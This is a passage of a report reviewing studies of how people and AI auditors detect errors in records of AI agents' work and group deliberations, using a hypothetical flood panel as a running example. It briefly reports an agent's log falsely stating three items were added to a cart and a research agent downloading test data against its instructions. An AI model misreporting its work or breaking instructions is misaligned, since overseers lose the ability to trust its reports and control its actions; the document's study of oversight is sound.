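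Readers without special knowledge can judge some other kinds of quality. In *Article Feedback Tool*, a study of a feature that let Wikipedia readers rate articles, students could generally tell high-quality articles from low-quality ones, and the feature did not influence their judgement. But these judgements often rely on an article's length, style and references, and a false statement can be well written. Readers may also pay little attention to the references. In *Reference Blindness* (2011), 17 of 23 students called references an important sign of credibility, but only six noticed that the researchers had tampered with them.

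Lucassen's participants did not see the editing history, so the experiment can't show whether it would have helped them. To find out, a researcher could plant errors in some articles, give half of the readers an accurate history that includes the edits introducing the errors, and compare how many errors each group found. The history might help even novices if it contained an earlier, correct version or an editor's objection. If an article had been wrong from its first version and nobody had objected, readers would still need to know something about engines to spot the error.

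### Making a long history readable

An article's history can be hard to study because of its length, even for someone who wants to. Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence has more than 18,000 edits to individual sections, most of which don't change its scientific content. *WIKISTAR* (Ehrlich, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that picks out the scientific changes.

Wikipedia stores each version of an article as one long text, without linking a section to its earlier versions. WikiSTAR therefore splits every version into sections, keeps the ones that changed, and searches earlier versions for a section with a similar title or content. A language model then compares the two versions of the section and gives the edit one or more of ten labels, such as new scientific information, or marks it as non-scientific. Users can see how often each kind of edit occurred over time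 and in which sections, read AI-written summaries, and open the original edits that were summarized.

One of the labels covers changes in how an article presents a scientific point. In the article on DNA sequencing, for example, an editor changed a statement that good data was "easier" to obtain from pure DNA to say that it was "only possible" with relatively pure DNA. An overseer would want to find small changes like this, but they are the hardest for the system to label. On a test set of 1,387 human-labelled edits, the public version's model was right only 41% of the time when it applied this label.

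The model also gave a scientific label to 22% of the non-scientific test edits. If 90% of the 18,000 edits are non-scientific and the same rate applies, the model would wrongly give a scientific label to about 3,560 of them, roughly twice the 1,800 edits that are scientific. The real number is probably lower, because the researchers chose test edits to cover every label, which likely brought in more borderline cases. Even so, a user should open the edits behind a chart before relying on it.

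The user study had only three participants: a Wikipedia editor who was also a doctoral candidate in physics, a journalist who covers disinformation, and a researcher in the history and philosophy of science. Each explored an article of their choice for 15 minutes. All three gave the top rating to the statement that WikiSTAR would let them do research that hadn't been practical before. Ehrlich and colleagues did not measure whether anyone found an error.

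The researcher did answer a real question, though. In the article on the Ising model, a mathematical model from physics, the system had placed material on neuroscience under "social sciences". The history showed that this was because editors had renamed the section "Neuroscience" only in 2022. The journalist liked the summaries but also wanted to see the original edits to check them. The flood panel's auditor could work similarly, starting with a question, such as when the pumps dropped out of the draft, and then reading the messages from that week.

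## Finding errors by reading the record

The Wikipedia experiments measured how much readers trusted a text. An auditor also has to find what is wrong with it, and a smaller group of studies has counted the errors people catch. Most of these studies use the trace of a single AI system, which is much simpler than four weeks of discussion among eight members. Even so, in the two studies closest to an auditor's task, people missed about half of the wrong answers.

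### Following an AI agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser. Its trace includes a plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents.

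In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among the completed attempts, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve savings calculations were wrong.

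The aquarium errors were small but changed the answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct figure. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The single failed pizza order is the most instructive case for an overseer. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant read and believed this, but the cart held only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error, so someone had to check the cart. Similarly, if the flood panel's data agent writes that it has checked the latest survey, the auditor can't tell from that statement alone whether it did.

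These results can't be used to calculate a rate of missed errors, because the participants were steering the agent as well as checking it. Nine of the 12 complained that the trace contained text, plans or screenshots that were long, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three condensed displays of the trace. Participants looked at a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. The full trace was available beside each display.

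| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers caught | Right answers misjudged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order, joined by arrows | 9 of 23 | 1 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short written justification, linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 2 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 | 0 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

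The specification did best and the flowchart worst, but the evidence for this ranking is weak. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. The scoring also differed, because a participant who answered that they had insufficient information was counted as catching the error for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

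Participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues liked the full trace least on average, but it came first when eight of them were asked which display would best help them check an answer.

### Faster checking with the same misses

The third study tested a design that linked a specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that its status was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. The researchers wrote these entries by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reader saw a green tick.

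Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original display and 37 of 48 with the new one.

Calculations from the published averages show that both extra correct judgements were about right answers. Participants rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one. With either display, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%).

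The paper reports its results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages with the new and the original display, *s* is the standard deviation (the typical spread of the results), and *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. For example, when participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the original. With *s* at about 1.34 and *J* at 0.96, *g* is 0.96 × 1.18 / 1.34, or about 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

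| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when the participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the participant missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

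The confidence interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study can't establish that the new display makes no difference. The time saved on errors that participants caught could be large or nonexistent. Only the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence excludes zero, and only barely. That interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 22 missed errors were independent, when they came from only 12 people.

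A sample this small can show how people make mistakes, but it can't establish how often they make them. If the rise in confidence is real, it is a serious problem, because an auditor who misses an error but feels unsure may ask a colleague to look, while one who has just seen a column of green ticks will probably sign.

### A reasonable-looking process

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another believed the result because the agent's steps seemed logical. Participants caught the smallest share of errors with the flowchart, which put most emphasis on the process. In the third study, participants tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

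It is reasonable to judge an answer by how someone reached it, and participants did find real errors this way, for example by noticing that the agent had skipped a step. But a good plan can fail in one small detail of its execution, and a summary of the plan leaves that detail out. The flood panel could follow a sensible procedure, gathering data, estimating costs, hearing objections and voting, and still use the wrong flood height.

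A record that includes every detail can be hard to follow. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described long AI reasoning traces as repetitive and poorly structured, and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the AI system corrected itself or changed direction. A discussion among eight members would contain far more changes of direction. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore recommend an overview with links to the details, but their third study suggests that such links may save time without helping people catch more errors.

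Reorganising a record can also make it harder to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people short AI explanations in six formats. The explanations averaged about four steps, and some contained one planted error. The most popular format stated a plan and then carried it out. Participants located the error in 57.1% of the flawed explanations in this format, compared with 95.5% for plain step-by-step text. They also raised more false alarms with it (19.2% against 7.7%), but that gap is only a few answers because each format received at most 50 judgements.

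Structure alone doesn't explain the difference. A format that split the problem into smaller questions did nearly as well as plain text for locating errors (90.5%), but had the highest false alarm rate (20.8%). So an auditor's preference for an argument map is poor evidence that the map helps. The high figures for plain text also come from very short records, where the error is a wrong calculation or a false premise on the page. The Microsoft participants read much longer traces and could sometimes find the errors only on a website.

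Omissions are particularly easy to accept. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people checked chains of AI reasoning that contained different kinds of flaw. They overlooked the error and reported high agreement or trust in 27.5% of the trials where something was missing, compared with 14.5% of those with a contradiction. The panel's failure to answer the care-home owner is also an omission, so an auditor who reads only for false statements could easily miss it.

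A conclusion can be right even if the record contains an error. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), errors in individual steps of AI reasoning seldom affect the final answer, partly because the AI system often abandons the faulty line of thought. Similarly, a member of a group might give a wrong figure in the first week of a discussion and another member might correct it in the second. An auditor who flagged the group's plan because of the first message would be raising a false alarm.

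### Knowing the answer first

An auditor usually reads the conclusion before the record, and this may affect what they find. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people judged an AI system's answers, knowing that it was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned the AI system for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the AI system's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all of them.

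On average, participants shifted further towards the AI system's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. Someone who started with 50% confidence in the answer would end at about 82% if it was right and about 69% if it was wrong. Some participants found out that an answer was wrong by getting the AI system to contradict itself. Half of the participants had first read arguments for both answers, which helped them when the AI system was wrong but did not measurably improve their overall accuracy.

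In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and better tools. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read a detailed answer from GPT-4, gave another estimate, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online before making their final judgement. They earned $17.50 per question. A randomly chosen half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4.

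The suggestions did not help. Final accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without, while GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, including the answers that were wrong. This also happened among later participants, who could earn an extra $15 for almost every correct answer.

The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that participants became surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in its answer. That's plausible, but the study didn't randomly assign who saw the answer. The questions GPT-4 got wrong may be ones where the easily available evidence is misleading, so that an unbiased reader would have gone wrong too. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 main participants and two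 scored very low, so the group is too small and varied to show which explanation is right.

As a precaution, the flood panel's auditor could read the evidence and objections first, write down what they seem to support, and only then open the plan. None of these studies tested that order with a discussion record.

Readers may also know how the decision turned out, which can bias their judgement of it. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told a particular outcome judged it more likely than people who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people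 rated a doctor's decision to operate more favourably if the patient survived than if the patient died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both cases.

These biases matter less to the flood auditor, who reads the record before anyone builds the wall, than to an inquiry held years later. If water had come up through the drains by then, the care-home owner's message would look like an obvious warning and the panel would look careless. If the river had never risen, a reader of the same record might think the panel had been right to move on. An inquiry could ask reviewers from another city to judge the record as it stood on the day of the vote, before telling them what happened.

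### Conclusion, summary or full record

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a version of the fair test described in the first section, using the reasoning of one AI system. They randomly assigned participants to groups of 25 that saw only the system's answer, the answer with a summary of its reasoning, or the answer with the full trace. The participants were high-school graduates who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems, which were difficult entrance-exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant judged eight answers, four of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

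The paper reports how many right and wrong answers people accepted. The table converts these figures into hit rates and false alarm rates.

| What participants saw with the problem | Hit rate (wrong answers rejected) | False alarm rate (right answers rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% |

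In the study by Palod and colleagues, traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but only by leading them to reject fewer right answers. People accepted wrong answers 54.2% of the time without a trace and 54.0% of the time with one, so the figures for wrong answers don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The new display in the Microsoft study showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

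Suppose these rates apply to 1,000 decisions, 50 of which are flawed. Reviewers would catch about 23 of the flawed decisions with or without the full trace. With the trace, they would wrongly flag about 238 sound decisions, compared with 376 without it. The trace would therefore reduce the time the city wastes on sound plans, but not the number of bad plans it approves.

However, with about 100 wrong answers per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more in the hit rate. It could have missed a smaller benefit from the trace.

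Participants' opinions of the trace were a poor guide to its value. When they said a trace had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. This fits the Microsoft finding that a convincing process makes people less critical. A fourth group, which saw arguments for and against each answer, had the highest hit rate, at 53.1%.

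A short search found no experiment that randomly gave reviewers the conclusion, a summary or the full record of a discussion among people, or among people and AI agents, and then counted the errors they found, though one may exist. The closest experiments with human groups compare open and closed decisions, but they measure whether people accept the outcome.

*Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011) describes a study in which people read invented accounts of decisions at a school. They were more willing to accept how a decision was made if they learned the reasons for the decision, even when the decision-makers had met behind closed doors and explained themselves afterwards. Full openness improved on this only when the discussion was respectful and well argued. *Transparency actually* (de Fine Licht) reports an experiment with 1,099 participants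 in which actual transparency had no direct effect on whether people accepted a decision. How transparent they thought the decision was depended largely on cues such as statements from outsiders.

Measuring whether overseers accept a decision is a poor substitute for measuring whether they find its errors, because an overseer should not accept a flawed decision, however open the process was. A direct test with planted flaws would need roughly 390 independent judgements of flawed decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 60%. That is about four times as many as Palod and colleagues had, and each judgement would take much longer because reviewers would be reading weeks of discussion instead of the solution to an exam problem.

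## Finding errors with AI auditors

An AI auditor can read four weeks of messages in minutes, so a city could use one to check the record of every decision instead of only a chosen fifth of them. Researchers have tested AI auditors almost entirely on records of AI agents working without people. In those tests, the auditors were very accurate at checking a report against a well-organised record. They were much worse at finding the step where a group went wrong, and some rejected sound work more often when it came with a longer account of how the worker had checked it.

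### The decisive mistake

Failure attribution means identifying from a log which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. The formal definition comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Let *τ* be a run, meaning the full sequence of actions and results, and let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace agent *i*'s action at step *t* with a correct one, leave every earlier step alone and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run *τ*′. The original action was a decisive mistake if

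*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest is the decisive one. Suppose the flood panel's data agent gave the old flood height, which made the planned wall too low, and the cost agent later used an outdated price for concrete. Correcting the price would still leave the wall too low, so only the mistake about the flood height was decisive.

The definition fits an overseer's job imperfectly. It starts from a failed run, but the flood auditor has to find out whether the plan is flawed at all. Omissions also have no obvious step. Any of the other seven members could have answered the care-home owner on any day, so there is no single action to replace.

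Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs of AI teams that had failed to answer research questions, and three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the decisive mistake in each. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels and sometimes disagreed about those until they discussed them.

Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having a language model search the logs:

- **Whole log at once:** the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
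- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- **Halving:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The table shows how often GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right without being given the correct answer to the research question. The short logs had at most 10 steps and the long ones up to 130.

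| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent at fault, probably because the model could compare all the agents before choosing one. In short logs, no method was better than guessing at finding the step where the error occurred.

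The other two methods struggle with long logs, probably because each needs many correct judgments in a row. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, a step-by-step search has only a 23% chance (0.95²⁹) of reaching a mistake at step 30. Finding a mistake in a 128-step log by repeated halving takes seven correct choices, and a model that gets each one right 80% of the time will succeed in 21% of cases (0.8⁷).

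Zhang and colleagues also combined two methods by reading the whole log to choose an agent, then checking that agent's steps one at a time. This found the step with the mistake in 12.3% of the long logs, but used almost nine times as much text as reading the log once. An auditor may not need the exact step, though. Reading the whole log once got within five steps of the mistake 43% of the time, so a person would know roughly where to look.

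Newer models do far better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on the same benchmark. The best scores for finding the step with the error were 52.4% on short logs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39.3% on long ones (Claude Opus 4.8), so every model picked the wrong step in most of the long logs. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long logs. Judging by the percentages, the test probably included only 28 long logs, so each one changes a score by 3.6 percentage points and the order of the models means little.

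Zheng and colleagues also found evidence that small open models hold more information about the mistake than their answers show. When asked, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters found the right step in 12.7% of the short logs. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity found it in 47.6%. However, the classifier was trained on labelled logs, so it may partly have learned where in a log mistakes tend to occur.

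### What the log has to contain

The logs in the 2025 benchmark contain what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes at least 21% of those failures impossible to attribute reliably. They built a benchmark of 220 failed runs that also includes each agent's instructions, the messages it could see, the results from its tools and a description of the whole system.

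| What the AI auditor could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Only what the agents wrote | 54% | 17% |

The missing inputs mattered most for finding the step. Suppose someone on the flood panel posts the new survey, and the cost agent keeps using the old flood height. If the record contains only messages, an auditor can't tell whether the agent ignored the survey or the software that passes messages to the agent failed to deliver it. A deliberation record should therefore store the input each AI member had whenever it wrote something. Nobody can do the same for the residents, because they may not have read a message that appeared on their screens.

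Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the three systems tested. When the decisive step fell in the first third of a run, the AI auditor found it 8% of the time, compared with 19% for the middle third and 52% for the last. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that a bad early assumption may not cause visible trouble until much later. The outdated height entered the flood panel's discussion at the start, so it may be the kind of mistake AI auditors are worst at tracing.

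The two benchmarks also assign blame differently. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Chen, Wang and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable, so they blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it didn't. If the flood panel had assigned one agent to verify all figures in the third week, the data agent would be responsible under the first definition and the verifying agent under the second. Both answers are useful to a city, which can use the first to improve its data source and the second to improve its checks. But an AI auditor that learned one definition would score lower on a benchmark that used the other.

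### Replaying a run with one step changed

Researchers can sometimes test a diagnosis by running the agents again instead of relying on experts' labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues let their AI auditor restart a failed run from a suspicious step and try changes. This raised its step accuracy only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3% when it knew the correct answer to the task and from 26.1% to 27.6% when it didn't.

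In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) score a diagnosis by whether its proposed fix works, without using labels. Their AI agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and handling product recalls. An AI model reads a failed run, which has 66 steps on average, then names one step and supplies one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its exact state before that step and takes the replacement action, and then the original agent continues. The software repeats this five times because the agent may behave differently each time.

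Some runs would succeed on a second attempt without any help. The software therefore also replays the agent's original action five times from the same point, as a placebo:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

When the software replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the runs succeeded. Without this placebo, a useless diagnosis could have received credit for those successes.

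In one failed run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed to send a complete email. Most of the models rewrote the email at step 43. After most of these rewrites, the agent succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five after the original email, a repair of 80 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. The agent then failed every time, compared with three successes in five attempts after the original refund, a repair of −60 points.

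The 13 models tested achieved average repairs of 32.3 to 51.3 points across 62 failures, five of which no model could repair. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly better than any other.

The results also raise doubts about benchmarks based on labels. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of cases, more often than any other model, but ranked only eighth for repairs. But a successful repair needn't identify the original mistake. Making an agent read a document it skipped may fix a run that went wrong much earlier. Replay therefore shows where someone could still have corrected a decision, which isn't always where the mistake was made.

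In a second test, five AI supervisors watched runs as they unfolded, without knowing how they would end, and could replace one action before it took effect. They intervened in 59 to 62 of the 62 runs heading for failure (a hit rate of 95–100%) and in 1 to 8 of the 25 runs heading for success (a false alarm rate of 4–32%). Most of the successful runs came from one stronger agent whose style the supervisors might have recognized, but they didn't raise more false alarms about successful runs by the weaker agents.

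Noticing that a run needed help was easier than helping. The interventions raised the success rate of failing runs by only 30.6 to 45.5 points. GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by 45.2 points when it read the finished run, but by only 30.6 when it intervened live. It tended to step in early and make the agent look something up, and the agent could still make its mistake afterwards. For this model, at least, reading the complete record worked better than intervening live, whereas the spreadsheet paper discussed earlier in this report favoured taking part in decisions over reviewing them afterwards.

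Canale and Soulis could replay these runs because the simulated shop always responded the same way and a program could check whether the agent had succeeded. The flood panel has neither advantage, but the city could replay a part of the work that involved only AI agents. It could give the cost agent the new flood height, keep everything else the same, and see whether the estimate changed enough to affect the vote.

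### Checking a report against its record

An AI auditor can also start from the conclusion and look for the evidence behind each claim. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents carry out scientific research over many rounds. After each request from one agent to another, the software saves the request, the result and the agents' conversations. It also keeps every version of the code and data. An AI auditor can search these records but can't change them.

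To test the auditor, the researchers took 50 claims from one of the system's reports, on classifying stars, and altered 25 of them. Some alterations changed a number, while others removed a caveat or described a check that had never happened. The auditor labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of altered claims.

They scored the auditor with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged claims that are false. Recall, *R*, is the hit rate, the share of false claims that the auditor flags.

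F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An auditor that flagged 24 of the 25 false claims and one true claim would have 96% precision, 96% recall and an F1 of 0.96. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. As the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average F1 of 0.965 with the structured record and 0.268 with the report alone.

The auditor's F1 of 0.268 is better read as a sign of caution than of uselessness, even though flagging all 50 claims without reading anything would score 0.667. With 25 true and 25 false claims, the auditor must have flagged roughly four to eight of the false ones to get that score. "Uncertain" did not count as a flag, though it is a sensible answer when there is nothing to check a claim against.

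F1 also depends on how common false claims are. An auditor that flags 96.5% of false claims and 3.5% of true ones has an F1 of 0.965 when half of the claims are false. If only 5% are false, which is more realistic, the same auditor's precision drops to 59% and its F1 to 0.73.

This experiment comes close to the fair test described in the first section, because the same auditor worked with and without the record. The benefit was very large, but it applies to only one kind of error. The researchers altered the report and left the record alone, so the record always contained the correct information. On the flood panel, the plan and the record both give the highest flood as 3.1 metres, so an auditor that compared the two would label the figure as supported whether or not it was correct.

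### Evidence in the wrong place

Queen and colleagues repeated the test with claims and records from two other systems: Kosmos, an AI system that runs its own research projects, and a general-purpose coding agent. The same auditor models scored lower on both, even though the records contained the evidence.

In the Kosmos records, the auditor had to notice that a report had raised a data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. The data summary pointed to another file instead of giving the true figure, and three of six audits missed the change. In another case, the correct number appeared in the output of a computer notebook but not in the main results table, and four of nine audits missed the error.

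The coding agent kept its logs, code and results in one large folder without an overall structure. One altered report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was spread over separate experiments, with nothing to connect them, and all three audits missed the omission. Elsewhere, summaries mixed results from different versions of a model, so an auditor could find a number that matched the report but came from the wrong version.

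The flood panel could easily produce a record like this. The resident's warning might be in the second week's messages, a photograph of the drains might be in a shared folder, and the decision to drop pumps might be in a draft that links to neither. The record would contain all three, but an auditor would have to realise that they were related. A decision graph could link the warning directly to the claim it disputes.

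The comparison calls for some caution because Queen and colleagues designed the winning record themselves and the three systems had made different claims. They had AI graders rate the difficulty of each altered claim without knowing which system it came from. After they adjusted for difficulty, the auditor still found more of the false claims in their own system's reports.

The auditor also helped uncover errors that nobody had planted. In a project on proteins, it traced some suspicious predictions to a round in which the research agent had downloaded the test data, against its instructions. The researchers restored the state saved before that round, blocked the download and continued. In a project on genes, an audit showed that the agent had treated all genes whose names began with "CD" as one family, which makes no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion.

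### People with an AI auditor

Queen and colleagues also tested whether the auditor helps people. They had an AI system write a research paper from one of their records and planted 36 errors in it, leaving out any that seemed too easy or almost impossible to find. Eight machine-learning researchers then each had an hour to review the paper.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, full record and AI auditor |
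|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Fourteen times as many is a striking difference, even with so few people. But one group had both the full record and an AI auditor, while the other had neither and was not allowed to use any AI tools. Some of the gain might have come from giving reviewers an AI assistant that could search the code, with no further record. Separating the effects would take two more groups, one with the record but no assistant and one with an assistant but no record. The automated test suggests that the record helps an AI auditor a great deal, but it doesn't show how much the record would help a person, or how much it adds for an assistant that already has the code.

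Even the better group found only about a tenth of the planted errors in an hour. The reports that matched no planted error weren't necessarily false alarms, because a paper written by AI may also contain mistakes that nobody planted. The study therefore gives no false alarm rate.

A person can correct the auditor. In one session, the auditor flagged a statistical inconsistency, and the reviewer pointed to a figure that seemed to contradict the finding. The auditor worked out that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew its claim. That was a good outcome, but an auditor that withdraws claims when someone objects might also withdraw a correct one. If the flood panel's drafting agent or a supporter of the wall could argue with the auditor, the city should keep a record of that conversation too.

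### Looking where the reasoning divides

A third approach starts from disagreement among AI agents. Groups of agents often settle a question by voting, which can discard a correct minority answer, as happened in about 5% of the medical cases described earlier. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a system that replaces the vote.

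The software breaks each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges steps that have nearly the same meaning. This produces a tree in which agents share a path while they agree and split where they disagree. At each fork, an AI auditor reads the shared reasoning so far and the next few steps of every branch. It picks the branch with the best-supported reasoning and follows it to the next fork. The auditor's training examples included some in which the popular branch was wrong, so that it would not learn to always choose the most popular one.

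In one example, the agents worked on a problem about pizzas. One branch mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another counted a guest named Kate whom the problem never mentioned. Both errors are easy to miss in a long solution but fairly obvious when the competing steps are side by side.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on harder problems from the AMC mathematics competitions.

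| Method | Correct minority recovered, GSM8K | Correct majority kept, GSM8K | Correct minority recovered, AMC | Correct majority kept, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AI judge that reads every full solution | 6.7% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| AgentAuditor | 65.4% | 97.3% | 81.8% | 91.7% |

By definition, a majority vote is right only when the majority is right. AgentAuditor can therefore beat voting by picking out correct minorities, as long as it doesn't overturn too many correct majorities. On GSM8K it sided with 65.4% of correct minorities and overturned 2.7% of correct majorities, so it is more accurate than voting if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. On AMC, it needs about one for every ten. Across four benchmarks and four ways of organising the agents, it was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than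 voting. It also used 45% less text than the AI judge, because it read only the parts where the agents disagreed.

These were small models, and the advantage shrank with stronger ones. With the strongest model tested, it was less than one percentage point on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues also note that the system can't help if no agent found the right answer, or if they all reasoned the same way.

The list of forks may be more useful to an overseer than the auditor's choices. The flood panel's question has no answer key, so an AI system shouldn't decide which side was right about the pumps. A tree of the discussion would show the care-home owner's objection as a branch that nobody else followed, and the auditor could read that part first. But the software merges similar steps, so it might confuse her objection with the opposite claim, like the similarity measures described earlier.

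### Longer traces and false alarms

An AI auditor's verdict can change even when the decision and the evidence stay the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models 19 tasks in which an assistant had recommended a restaurant. Each request listed several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The recommendation either met all of them or broke exactly one. Whenever it broke one, a customer review on the page revealed the problem.

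The researchers varied the trace, an account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation. Some versions had no trace, and others had a four-step summary. The two longest traces went through the requirements one by one, and the second of these also included a claim that one requirement had been double-checked. The traces came from templates and described no real work. The five models made 4,551 usable judgements.

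The models caught at least 99% of the flawed recommendations at every trace length, despite the traces' confident tone. Trace length did affect how often they flagged sound recommendations as flawed. The table shows the three models with the largest increases in these false alarms. Its last column comes from a version that labeled every review with the restaurant's name.

| Model | False alarms, no trace | False alarms, last trace | False alarms, last trace with labels |
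|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen's average reported confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected a sound recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so a city could not filter out Qwen's false alarms by ignoring its less confident rejections.

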